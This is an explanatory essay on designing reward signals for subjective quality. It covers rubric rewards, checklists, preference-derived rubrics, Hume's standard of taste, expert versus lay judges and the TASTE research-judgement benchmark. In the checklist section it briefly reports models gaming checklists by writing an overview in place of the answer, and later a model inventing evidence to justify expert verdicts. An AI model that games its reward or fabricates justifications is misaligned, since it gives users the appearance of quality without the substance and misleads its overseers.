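The best argument for explicit criteria is that their faults are easier to find and fix than those of a learned score. OpenAI's reward model for summaries rewarded length as well as quality, although nobody had decided that length should count. A developer who discovers such a bias can't fix it by deleting a line from the reward model. The usual remedy is to collect more comparisons, retrain the model and check whether the bias is gone. If a written list of criteria had included "longer summaries are better", a reader would probably have objected.

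A rubric is a list of criteria that people can argue about without knowing anything about machine learning. If a novelist objects to the criterion that every story needs a moral, the developer can quickly remove it. A rubric can also leave a record of each judgement. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the rubric as a contract. Its system stores which criteria an output met, how many points each was worth and where the judges disagreed.

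Anyone can inspect the text of a rubric, but writing a criterion doesn't settle how to apply it, and the judge is usually still a language model. Looram and colleagues had two panels of five language models apply the same criteria to the same work. The panels agreed on 76% to 90% of verdicts, depending on which AI system had done the work. In the panel of smaller models, about three verdicts in ten came from a 3–2 vote.

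### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic recipe. For each prompt, a language model writes a list of criteria, seven or eight on average, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. An essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. An optional one is that it explains what one of his test results means. A second model then reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

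reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, the formula reduces to ordinary answer-checking.

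Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, and two models respond.

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper wants something that is hard to get | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| The ending changes how the reader sees the opening | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| At least one detail could only come from a lighthouse | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| The prose avoids stock phrases | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
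| Total (out of 2.9) | | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Story A is a quiet, closely observed piece with nothing at stake. Story B is tense, but its ending is predictable and it could take place in an office. Both score 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66, so training won't favour either, even though most readers would prefer one.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing, where some exam questions are harder than others and some separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply. They give each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and assume that an answer of quality z meets it with probability

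P(criterion met) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it, and a higher discrimination makes the curve steeper. The method then finds the quality that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, assuming in advance that most answers are near average, and uses that number as the reward.

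Suppose most stories give the keeper a goal, so that criterion is easy to meet and only loosely tied to quality (b = −1, a = 0.5). The transformed ending is hard to achieve and a strong sign of quality (b = 1, a = 1.5). The lighthouse detail is moderately difficult and a weak sign of quality (b = 0, a = 0.5), while avoiding stock phrases is somewhat harder and a better sign (b = 0.5, a = 1). With a standard normal prior, Story A scores 1.06 and Story B scores 0.30, so the two stories are no longer tied.

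But the rubric's author considered it essential for the keeper to have a goal, and in the winning story the keeper has none. The weights expressed how much each criterion should count, whereas the new numbers are estimates of how much each verdict reveals about a single underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues assume that such a quality exists and that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. That seems reasonable for medical answers but is much less obvious for fiction, where a writer may give up suspense for atmosphere. The developer also loses some control, because a neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and keeps adjusting them during training.

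The measured benefit is modest. A small model trained on this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the plain sum, averaged over four datasets, and the researchers trained each version only once. The gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria in medicine and science. The method may be more useful for saving money, since it can identify which criteria are worth judging. With half as many verdicts, it came within 0.1 points of the plain sum, which used a verdict on every criterion.

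### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a simpler method in which the judge marks each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubric rewards improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench marks answers against rubrics written by doctors, so some of the gain there may come from training on medical rubrics similar to those used in the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is harder to explain this way because multiple-choice answers aren't marked against rubrics.

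A separate experiment on a smaller set of HealthBench prompts helps show where the benefit comes from. Models trained on marks from a judge with neither a reference answer nor a rubric scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric that a language model had written without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%. With a rubric based on a reference answer, the score was 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. A reference answer alone, or a rubric written without one, therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from the reference-based rubric.

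Gunjal and colleagues found that the way criterion scores were combined mattered less than the criteria themselves. They got the best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, and removing the importance labels did no harm. This slightly weakens the view that rubrics make the standard explicit, because the judge's weighting of the criteria is then hidden. They acknowledge that fixed weights are easier to interpret, and leave the choice to developers. They didn't compare their rubrics with a reward model trained on preferences, and they tested medicine and science rather than matters of taste.

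Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had small models write answers of varying quality. A larger model used these answers to list the ways an answer could fail, then turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. The resulting checklists were better than those written from the instruction alone, which tended to repeat what the user had already said. A judge model scored each item from 0 to 100, and a program helped with things language models count badly, such as how often a letter appears. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

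Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks, but the paper's title overstates its results. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers satisfy every stated constraint, checklists raised the score from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered it to 69.5%. On AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests, Skywork raised the model's win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while checklists raised it only to 36.2%. Checklists work best when the user has stated requirements that someone can check, but a good reward model could still do better when much of what makes an answer good is left unstated.

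Models can game checklists too. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, Viswanathan and colleagues added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and suit its context. This illustrates the advantage claimed for rubrics, since the researchers could describe the fault in a sentence and add that sentence to the reward.

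*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, has the strongest results against reward models. Its judge lists the important differences between two answers and then writes weighted criteria for those differences, rather than applying a fixed rubric to each answer separately. It writes the criteria by following a general guide called a meta-rubric. It scores the pair on each criterion from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If Story A gets −2 for its stakes, with a weight of 3, and +1 for its ending, with a weight of 2, the result is (−6 + 2) / 5 = −0.8, and Story B wins. Separate checks cover anything a program can verify, such as a word limit.

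On four benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the answer already labelled as better, this system averaged 89.4, compared with 84.3 for the best open reward model that produces a single score. The comparison favours rubrics, because the judge had 235 billion parameters and the reward model 8 billion. Jia and colleagues also tested the system with a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B. The system then averaged 82.6, compared with 77.6 for an existing reward model based on the same 8-billion-parameter model, but it scored below the best reward model of that size. Replacing a reward model with the rubric system in training raised a model's average on five other benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3, although its score on one of them, a test of emotional intelligence, fell by a point.

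Some developers write principles for a model's behaviour as a whole rather than criteria for particular prompts. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choices replace some of the human choices used to train a reward model. Outsiders can read and criticise such principles just as they can a rubric, but the principles are necessarily broad. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that relying on a fixed set assumes that it covers everything that matters. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a single list of general criteria, such as conciseness, produced a worse model than training with rubrics tailored to each prompt. Broad principles probably work better as a guide to writing specific criteria, which is how Alibaba uses them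 in its meta-rubric.

### Inferring rubrics from people's choices

Developers can use people's preferences to produce written criteria. If raters have picked the better of two outputs thousands of times, a language model can try to put into words what they were responding to. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes one version, which derives criteria from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers and keeps only those consistent with the original choice.

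*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the idea to image generation and editing, in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, which can read both text and images, receives a prompt, two images and the rater's choice. It writes five candidate rubrics that might explain why the rater preferred one image.
2. In a separate step, a model checks each candidate by asking whether it leads back to the rater's original choice.
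3. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the rubric and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then discards it.
4. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one organised rubric for the whole task.
5. During training, the image generator makes two pictures for each prompt. A judge compares them using the merged rubric, and the winner earns a fixed reward and the loser a fixed penalty.

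The check in the second step filters out explanations that don't fit the case they came from, but it can't show that an explanation is true. Suppose a rater chose a portrait for the sitter's expression, and the chosen portrait also happened to have warmer light. A rubric that favours warm light would pass. The paper calls the check a weak safeguard. Merging rubrics from many pairs should help only if the coincidences differ from pair to pair.

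The rubrics improved agreement with human choices by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points for three judges on four benchmarks. They also made the judges less sensitive to the order in which they saw the two images. Without a rubric, reversing the order changed the judges' results by 30 to 35 points. Rubrics written without human choices reduced this to between 28 and 32 points, while rubrics inferred from choices reduced it to about 10. This suggests that the benefit came partly from information about the standard in the choices, not just from having a rubric.

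Trained reward models still do well on data similar to their training data. HPSv3 agreed with 76.9% of choices in its own project's test set, more than two of the three judges with rubrics. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better at 78.3%. On a different benchmark, HPSv3 fell to 60.2%, and all three judges did better.

Models are much worse at writing a rubric without this kind of help. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer looks better, for instance by being longer or more neatly formatted. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Judges using these criteria were about 27 percentage points more accurate than judges using criteria written by models.

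*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the plausible explanation that a model asked for a rubric tends to describe a good answer in general, with criteria such as clarity and completeness that both of the answers being compared may meet. A useful criterion, such as whether the answer includes a particular safety warning, separates two answers that are close in quality.

Their method therefore builds a bank of criteria from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For each new prompt, it selects up to six of them. A judge compares the two answers on each selected criterion, and the method adds up the results:

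F = Σ (relevance to the prompt × general weight × verdict)

A positive F means that the first answer wins. Training adjusts the relevance and weights to reduce log(1 + e^(−F)) on the recorded choices. This is the Bradley-Terry loss introduced at the start, with F in place of the difference between two scores. The result is still a model of people's choices, but it is built from sentences a person can read. After each round, the method finds pairs that it gets wrong or only just gets right, has a language model write more answers that are plausible but worse, and adds criteria that tell the answers apart. The name comes from support vector machines, which are classifiers that also depend on the cases nearest the boundary.

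With the same judge throughout, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on RubricBench depended heavily on where the criteria came from:

| Source of the criteria | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| The judge itself | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Learned from preference data | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| People | 83.1% | 92.5% |

Learned criteria almost closed the gap, except on safety. These criteria had some advantage because Sun and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, one of the sources of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the two datasets may still reflect the same rating habits. The bigger limitation for questions of taste is that RubricBench's reviewers deliberately removed subjective criteria. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can learn to check whether a walking tour for elderly visitors includes rest breaks, but not that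 it can learn what makes a story moving.

A bad rubric can also be worse than none. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested a judge based on Qwen3-8B on 300 difficult pairs. The judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. These figures exaggerate what a developer could gain by picking good rubrics, because GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. But the harm from poor rubrics is worrying for anyone who generates them automatically. *C2* trains the judge to decide whether a rubric is misleading and to ignore it if so.

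### Criteria that change as people see outputs

Writing a rubric assumes that there is a standard to write down. The main objection to rubrics is that people often don't know what they want until they have seen some outputs.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a study of nine software practitioners who used a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Most of them worked on a simple task in which GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were. The researchers call the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift".

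The criteria drifted partly because people added new ones when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't imagined. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure what to do when a tweet contained "#Nike" and the model listed "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

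Nine people is a small sample, but the finding is more striking because the task was picking names out of tweets, which is about as objective as a judgement task gets. If criteria drift there, they presumably drift at least as much when people judge short stories.

Drift may not always bring people closer to what they want. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are just reacting to the particular outputs in front of them, and notes that language models do the same when they write criteria after seeing outputs. For example, the two participants with the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. In the second case, a developer who revises the rubric is lowering the standard to fit the model.

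*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, argues that seeing outputs can reveal a standard that someone already had but couldn't express, refine a vague one, or create a new one. In its example, someone asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several versions and realises that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The early pictures may have fully met the original request.

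Fourati and colleagues accept that a sufficiently good model would have predicted the neighbourhood café and drawn it straight away if the person had wanted it all along and failed to say so. But if looking at the pictures created the wish, they argue, the person might have rejected the café at the start, because they hadn't yet made the comparisons that made it appealing. This seems right for some creative work, though nobody knows how much. Such changes are also a problem for learning from choices, because someone who picks between two modern coffee shops before discovering the neighbourhood café is giving evidence about a standard they will soon abandon. Still, a rater who chooses between outputs has seen at least some of them, while the author of a rubric may not have seen any.

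RubricBench gives some reason not to overstate the objection. Its annotators wrote criteria before seeing any answers, and those criteria were very effective. But two people wrote criteria for each prompt, a senior reviewer kept only the ones they agreed on, and subjective criteria were removed. Writing the standard in advance therefore works well for the parts that people already agree on and can put into words.

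Defenders of rubrics can reply that a rubric can always be revised. When people discover a new kind of bad output, someone can add a line, as Viswanathan's team did. Jia and colleagues revised a meta-rubric written by experts and raised its score on one benchmark from 85.4 to 90.7, using the same judge and the same prompt.

To gain those 5.3 points, a specially trained model proposed 32 edited versions in each round, and the judge tested each version on about 2,000 pairs that people had already labelled, making about 64,000 comparisons a round. The researchers thought repeating this for every subject would take too much computation, so for specialised areas they compared the judge's mistakes with human labels, proposed changes and had experts audit them. On a set of varied requests in Chinese, the specialised guidance raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%.

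Changing a criterion also makes earlier grades out of date. Grading Viswanathan's 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, and a developer who changes a criterion that applies to every prompt has to repeat at least part of that work. People's grades go out of date too, and several practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to revise theirs.

Revising a rubric requires a way to decide whether each edit improves it. Alibaba's automatic search keeps an edit if it makes the judge agree with more of the recorded choices. A rubric revised this way is a readable account of what raters prefer, so if they like long summaries, it will tend to reward length too. The rubric sets a standard of its own only when a developer overrules the raters, for example by removing length as a criterion regardless of their choices. Its quality then depends on the developer's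 judgement.

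## Relying on expert judges instead of the crowd

A developer who overrules the raters needs a reason to think someone else's judgement is better. One old answer is that some people are better placed to judge than others, and the standard is whatever the good judges agree on. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic case for this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), and some researchers who train AI systems to judge quality still cite it.

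### Hume's argument

Hume starts from two beliefs that most people hold and that seem to conflict. Beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads, so it makes no more sense to ask for the "real" beauty of a thing than for its real sweetness. Yet anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would seem as confused as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. Hume keeps both beliefs by arguing that people are built to enjoy much the same things, but that most of them are in a poor position to judge any particular work. He asks five things of a judge:

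- Delicacy, which means noticing small qualities in a work even when they are mixed with others.
- Practice in the art concerned, and more than one look at the work itself.
- Comparison with better and worse examples, since someone who has heard only crude ballads will think them fine.
- Freedom from prejudice, including friendship or enmity towards the author and the habits of one's own time.
- Good sense, which is needed to follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.

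Hume concludes that the joint verdict of such people is the true standard of taste. To explain delicacy, he borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. The key proves that the two men could taste something the others missed, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. Hume still relies on how good judges feel to decide that.

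An obvious objection to relying on expert judges is that someone has to certify them. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's summary of the apparent circle, in which good art is what good critics approve, good critics are people with the five qualities, and people with the five qualities are those who approve good art. Hume replies that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. Windsor accepts this for good sense and prejudice but thinks delicacy is harder, because it seems to be evident only in judgements of art. His solution is the test of time. A critic can show delicacy in judging works whose reputation doesn't depend on any living critic, such as Homer's, which pleased readers in Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's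 Aesthetics* notes that recent readers see a regress rather than a circle, since someone must still decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough.

AI developers face the regress in practice because a picture generated last week hasn't yet stood the test of time. They tend to choose judges by credentials, such as a degree in creative writing, or by checking candidates against people they already trust. HPSv3, for example, tested its raters against professional artists, which leaves open who should choose the artists.

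Even good judges won't agree on everything. Hume says a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody is to blame for these differences. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these blameless differences, not because the judges converge. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) similarly argues that creative professionals' differences over mood or conceptual risk can't be reduced to error.

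### Experts and ordinary readers

If Hume is right, experts should often prefer different things from everyone else. The best-known early evidence that ordinary readers like AI writing is Porter and Machery's (2024) *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They showed 1,634 non-experts poems by ChatGPT and famous poets. The readers correctly identified whether a poem was written by AI or a person 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the poets' poems.

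Nature Asia describes a second experiment, in which 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. Readers who were told that a poem came from AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whether or not AI had written it, which is the sort of prejudice Hume warned about. Porter and Machery suspect that the AI poems did well because they were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for nonsense written by AI. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

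*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists several such studies, in which AI writing generally won when average readers judged it and lost when literary experts did. But the studies also used different models and texts, so the type of reader may not explain the whole difference.

A fairer test gives expert and lay judges the same kind of passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion to the study described earlier, did this with imitations of famous authors by trained writers and AI models. The 28 expert judges chose the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models had only a prompt. When the models had been fine-tuned on an author's books, the experts chose the AI passage 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI passages in both cases.

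The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges tended to mention flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, and what the imagery and syntax contributed to the meaning. This supports Porter and Machery's guess that non-experts reward simplicity.

In the earlier study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. The study measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. On the writing quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. If both passages in a pair were equally popular overall, two experts would have agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%.

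In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, an AI-text detector's scores for the prompted passages tracked the experts' dislikes, but general readers didn't mind the passages it flagged. The experts were therefore responding to something a program could find independently, although this doesn't settle whether other people should care about it.

Hume observed that many people who miss the beauty in a work can enjoy it once someone points it out. A developer could test expert judgments by showing ordinary readers the experts' reasons and letting them choose again. If the readers change their minds, the experts probably noticed something that readers want from a model. If they don't, a company that sells light fiction has little reason to favor the experts over its customers.

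Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages came from AI. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and writers began to value writing for its process and intention rather than its aesthetic quality. Hume's rule against prejudice favours the verdicts they gave before they knew. But someone who cares how a story was written isn't necessarily prejudiced, so developers have to choose whether to train on the verdicts given before the writers knew or those given after.

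### Anthropic's test of research judgement

Expert judges are easier to justify for research proposals, because few outsiders can tell whether an experiment would work or has already been done. But experts don't always agree about research either. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) points to wide variation among language researchers who judged the novelty of AI-written ideas.

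In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. (A graphic-design dataset has the same name.) They built it at Anthropic because automating safety research would require models that can tell a promising project from a poor one, a judgment no program can check.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. It read 93 real ones, worked out questions that might have led to them, and answered the questions with new proposals of 200 to 250 words. Several rounds of filtering left three proposals for each of 45 questions. The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, with four judges scoring each proposal from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a typical language model's idea, 3 meant something a research trainee might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant the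 work of an experienced full-time researcher. The judges also rated their confidence in each set of three as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
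|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Their headline result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, combines discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all preferences went from 53% to 49%. Agreement rose only among strongly confident preferences, from 59% to 68%, and with just 76 and 65 comparisons behind those figures, the difference could be chance. The filter made more of a difference, as strongly confident preferences after discussion were 19 points more likely than preferences in general to match another researcher's. Discussion may have helped people judge which of their opinions deserved confidence.

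Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both people found the text confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. More care and practice would fix most of these. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Further research might settle those. And 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which looks more like a difference in taste.

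The final benchmark leaves out difficult choices by including a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. For many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals, so they took a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. In the 50 pairs where they could use one person's scores for both proposals, agreement was 83%.

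Each of the 92 labels records one researcher's preference. One researcher supplied 38 of them and another 27, while four supplied none, so the labels are less of a collective judgment than the number of researchers suggests.

Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents. Each model's margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly better than chance, and the benchmark can't reliably rank the rest.

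Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions ruled this out. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and researchers therefore comes from a specific bias that developers may be able to fix.

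The 60% is out of date as a measure of the best models, because Anthropic and its competitors have released newer ones since August, including Claude Fable 5.2. Even a model that reached 77% would only have shown that it agrees with researchers when one proposal is clearly better. The benchmark excludes the close cases that someone choosing between two good projects needs help with. The labels also record which proposals researchers liked, so they don't measure whether a proposal would have succeeded.

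### Citations as a community's verdict

Citations show more about what happened to an idea after publication. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the scientific community's collective judgment and cites Hume in support. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, the researchers built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper had significantly more citations than the other. This matching prevents a model from scoring well just by preferring older papers or busier fields.

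Tong and colleagues trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. It is a generative reward model, meaning that it writes out its reasoning before it judges. It reads both titles and abstracts, and in training it earns a reward of 1 for picking the right paper and 0 otherwise. In testing, they count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

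The larger of the two main judges, based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%. The trained judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ends, so it learned something that carries over to new papers rather than memorising old ones.

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. Scoring a single idea is hard, so the model writes a group of G ideas and the judge compares every pair:

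reward for an idea = number of other ideas it beats / (G − 1)

Eight ideas produce 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or 0.71. The trained model's ideas beat the original model's in most comparisons. But unpublished ideas have no citations, so this evaluation relies on predicted rather than actual impact.

The main objection is that citations reflect an author's fame and a topic's popularity at the time as well as a paper's quality, and matching papers by field and date doesn't remove these effects. The judge's prompt omits author names, which makes it harder to reward fame directly, but the judge can easily learn which topics are popular. In one example, it correctly predicts that a paper on a new training algorithm will have more citations than one on a method for generating training data. Its stated reasons include the longer relevance of optimisation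 algorithms and "citation momentum". These are sensible grounds for predicting popularity, but they don't establish that the research is good.

Hume would probably have been sceptical as well. He thought that poetry kept the reputation it had won, whereas nothing was more subject to "chance and fashion" than the supposed decisions of science. Time might correct for fashion, and Tong and colleagues formally define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years. In practice they have to use the citations so far, and a paper from 2025 has had very little time to collect them. A model trained to propose ideas that such a judge likes may learn to follow the field's current enthusiasms, which an experienced researcher would sometimes want to resist.

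### Expert labels for video

Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, combined expert judges with a rubric to improve AI-generated video. They divided video aesthetics into 15 criteria under three headings: colour and lighting; fidelity, which includes sharpness and whether objects obey physics; and what they call plausibility, which covers choices such as camera angle and composition. For each of about 20,000 prompts, experts compared four generated videos under each heading and gave a brief reason, such as overexposure. The researchers then paired the best and worst videos for each prompt, using about 19,000 pairs for training and 2,500 for a benchmark.

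Before training InternVL 3.5 on these verdicts, Han and colleagues trained it on images that experts had labelled for 16 basic attributes, such as exposure and light source. InternVL 3.5 is a general model that reads images and text, and it could originally identify the type of shot composition only about 20% of the time. A model that can't recognise a centred shot is unlikely to judge composition well.

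Han and colleagues then gave the experts' verdicts and short reasons to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which expanded them into explanations covering all 15 criteria. The explanations sometimes contained made-up evidence that fit the verdict, which is a risk whenever a model expands an expert's brief comments into detailed training data. One described severe colour faults in a normal-looking video to explain why an expert had marked its colour down. Han and colleagues reduced the problem by generating several explanations and combining the parts that were most consistent with one another, as long as the scores on the criteria added up to the expert's verdict.

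After a final stage of reinforcement learning, the reward models beat existing ones on several aesthetic benchmarks. When Han and colleagues used them to train the video generator Wan2.2, its videos had better colour, more sophisticated lighting and richer detail. It is hard to say how much the experts contributed to these gains, because the rubric and the training in basic attributes presumably helped too.

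### What expert labels buy and cost

Expert judgement takes a lot of time. Ten researchers from a research fellowship and an independent research centre judged the AI safety proposals. They had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions and another hour to discuss them. With four researchers on each of the 45 questions, that comes to 90 hours of work, or about an hour for each pair in the benchmark. Apple's designers, by comparison, chose between web pages nearly five times a minute.

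A developer who replaced experts with a larger crowd could reliably measure what general readers like, but would still miss the clichés that only the experts minded. If the agreement rates for writing quality given above, 70% for experts and 54% for general readers, apply equally to every pair of passages, one expert would side with the majority of experts about 82% of the time. It would take a vote among about nine general readers to side with the majority of general readers as often.

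Many of the experts for hire come from professions that are in trouble. Deck (2025), in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI*, reported on journalists who work for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Several said they had taken the work to supplement or replace their journalism income because staff jobs were dwindling or freelance assignments had dried up. Some had more than a decade of experience. One early-career journalist said she took comfort from the work because it had shown her that AI models "still need us".

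The title of the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* suggests that the mood was less comfortable by June 2026. A reporter who had worked for Meta said that "AI would be the car and humans would be the fuel". These people developed the judgement that developers buy from them through years of paid reporting and editing. If those jobs keep disappearing, fewer people will get the practice that Hume thought a judge needed, and developers will have fewer experts to hire.

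## Learning many standards instead of one

Choices, rubrics and expert panels all produce one standard for everyone who uses the model. Some researchers think this is a mistake in matters of taste. If one person likes warm skin tones in a portrait and another likes cool ones, neither has misjudged the picture, and a score halfway between their tastes describes neither of them. Even Hume, who wanted a single standard, didn't blame a man for preferring Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. These researchers think a developer should learn several standards, perhaps one for each person, and apply whichever fits the user.

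Most preference datasets can't show how much people differ, because only a few raters judge each output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements of each answer and each pair of answers they tested. The answers responded to 50 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto for a social media page about success. For each request, raters scored 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs, which gave 31,250 judgements in all. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their votes spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

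Jiang and colleagues then compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models and several language-model judges. The scores tracked the ratings less well for answers that divided the raters or had similar average ratings. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models train mostly on pairs with a clear winner, and so give different scores to answers that people like equally on average. Training a model on those scores would then push it towards one of those answers for no good reason.

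Some of this drop would appear even with a perfect reward model. If every answer in a group averages about 3 out of 5, the averages differ little, and chance variation among 25 raters hides much of that difference. The average is also an odd target if tastes differ, because a reward model could predict it exactly without matching any individual rater's scores.

### What one score does with a divided population

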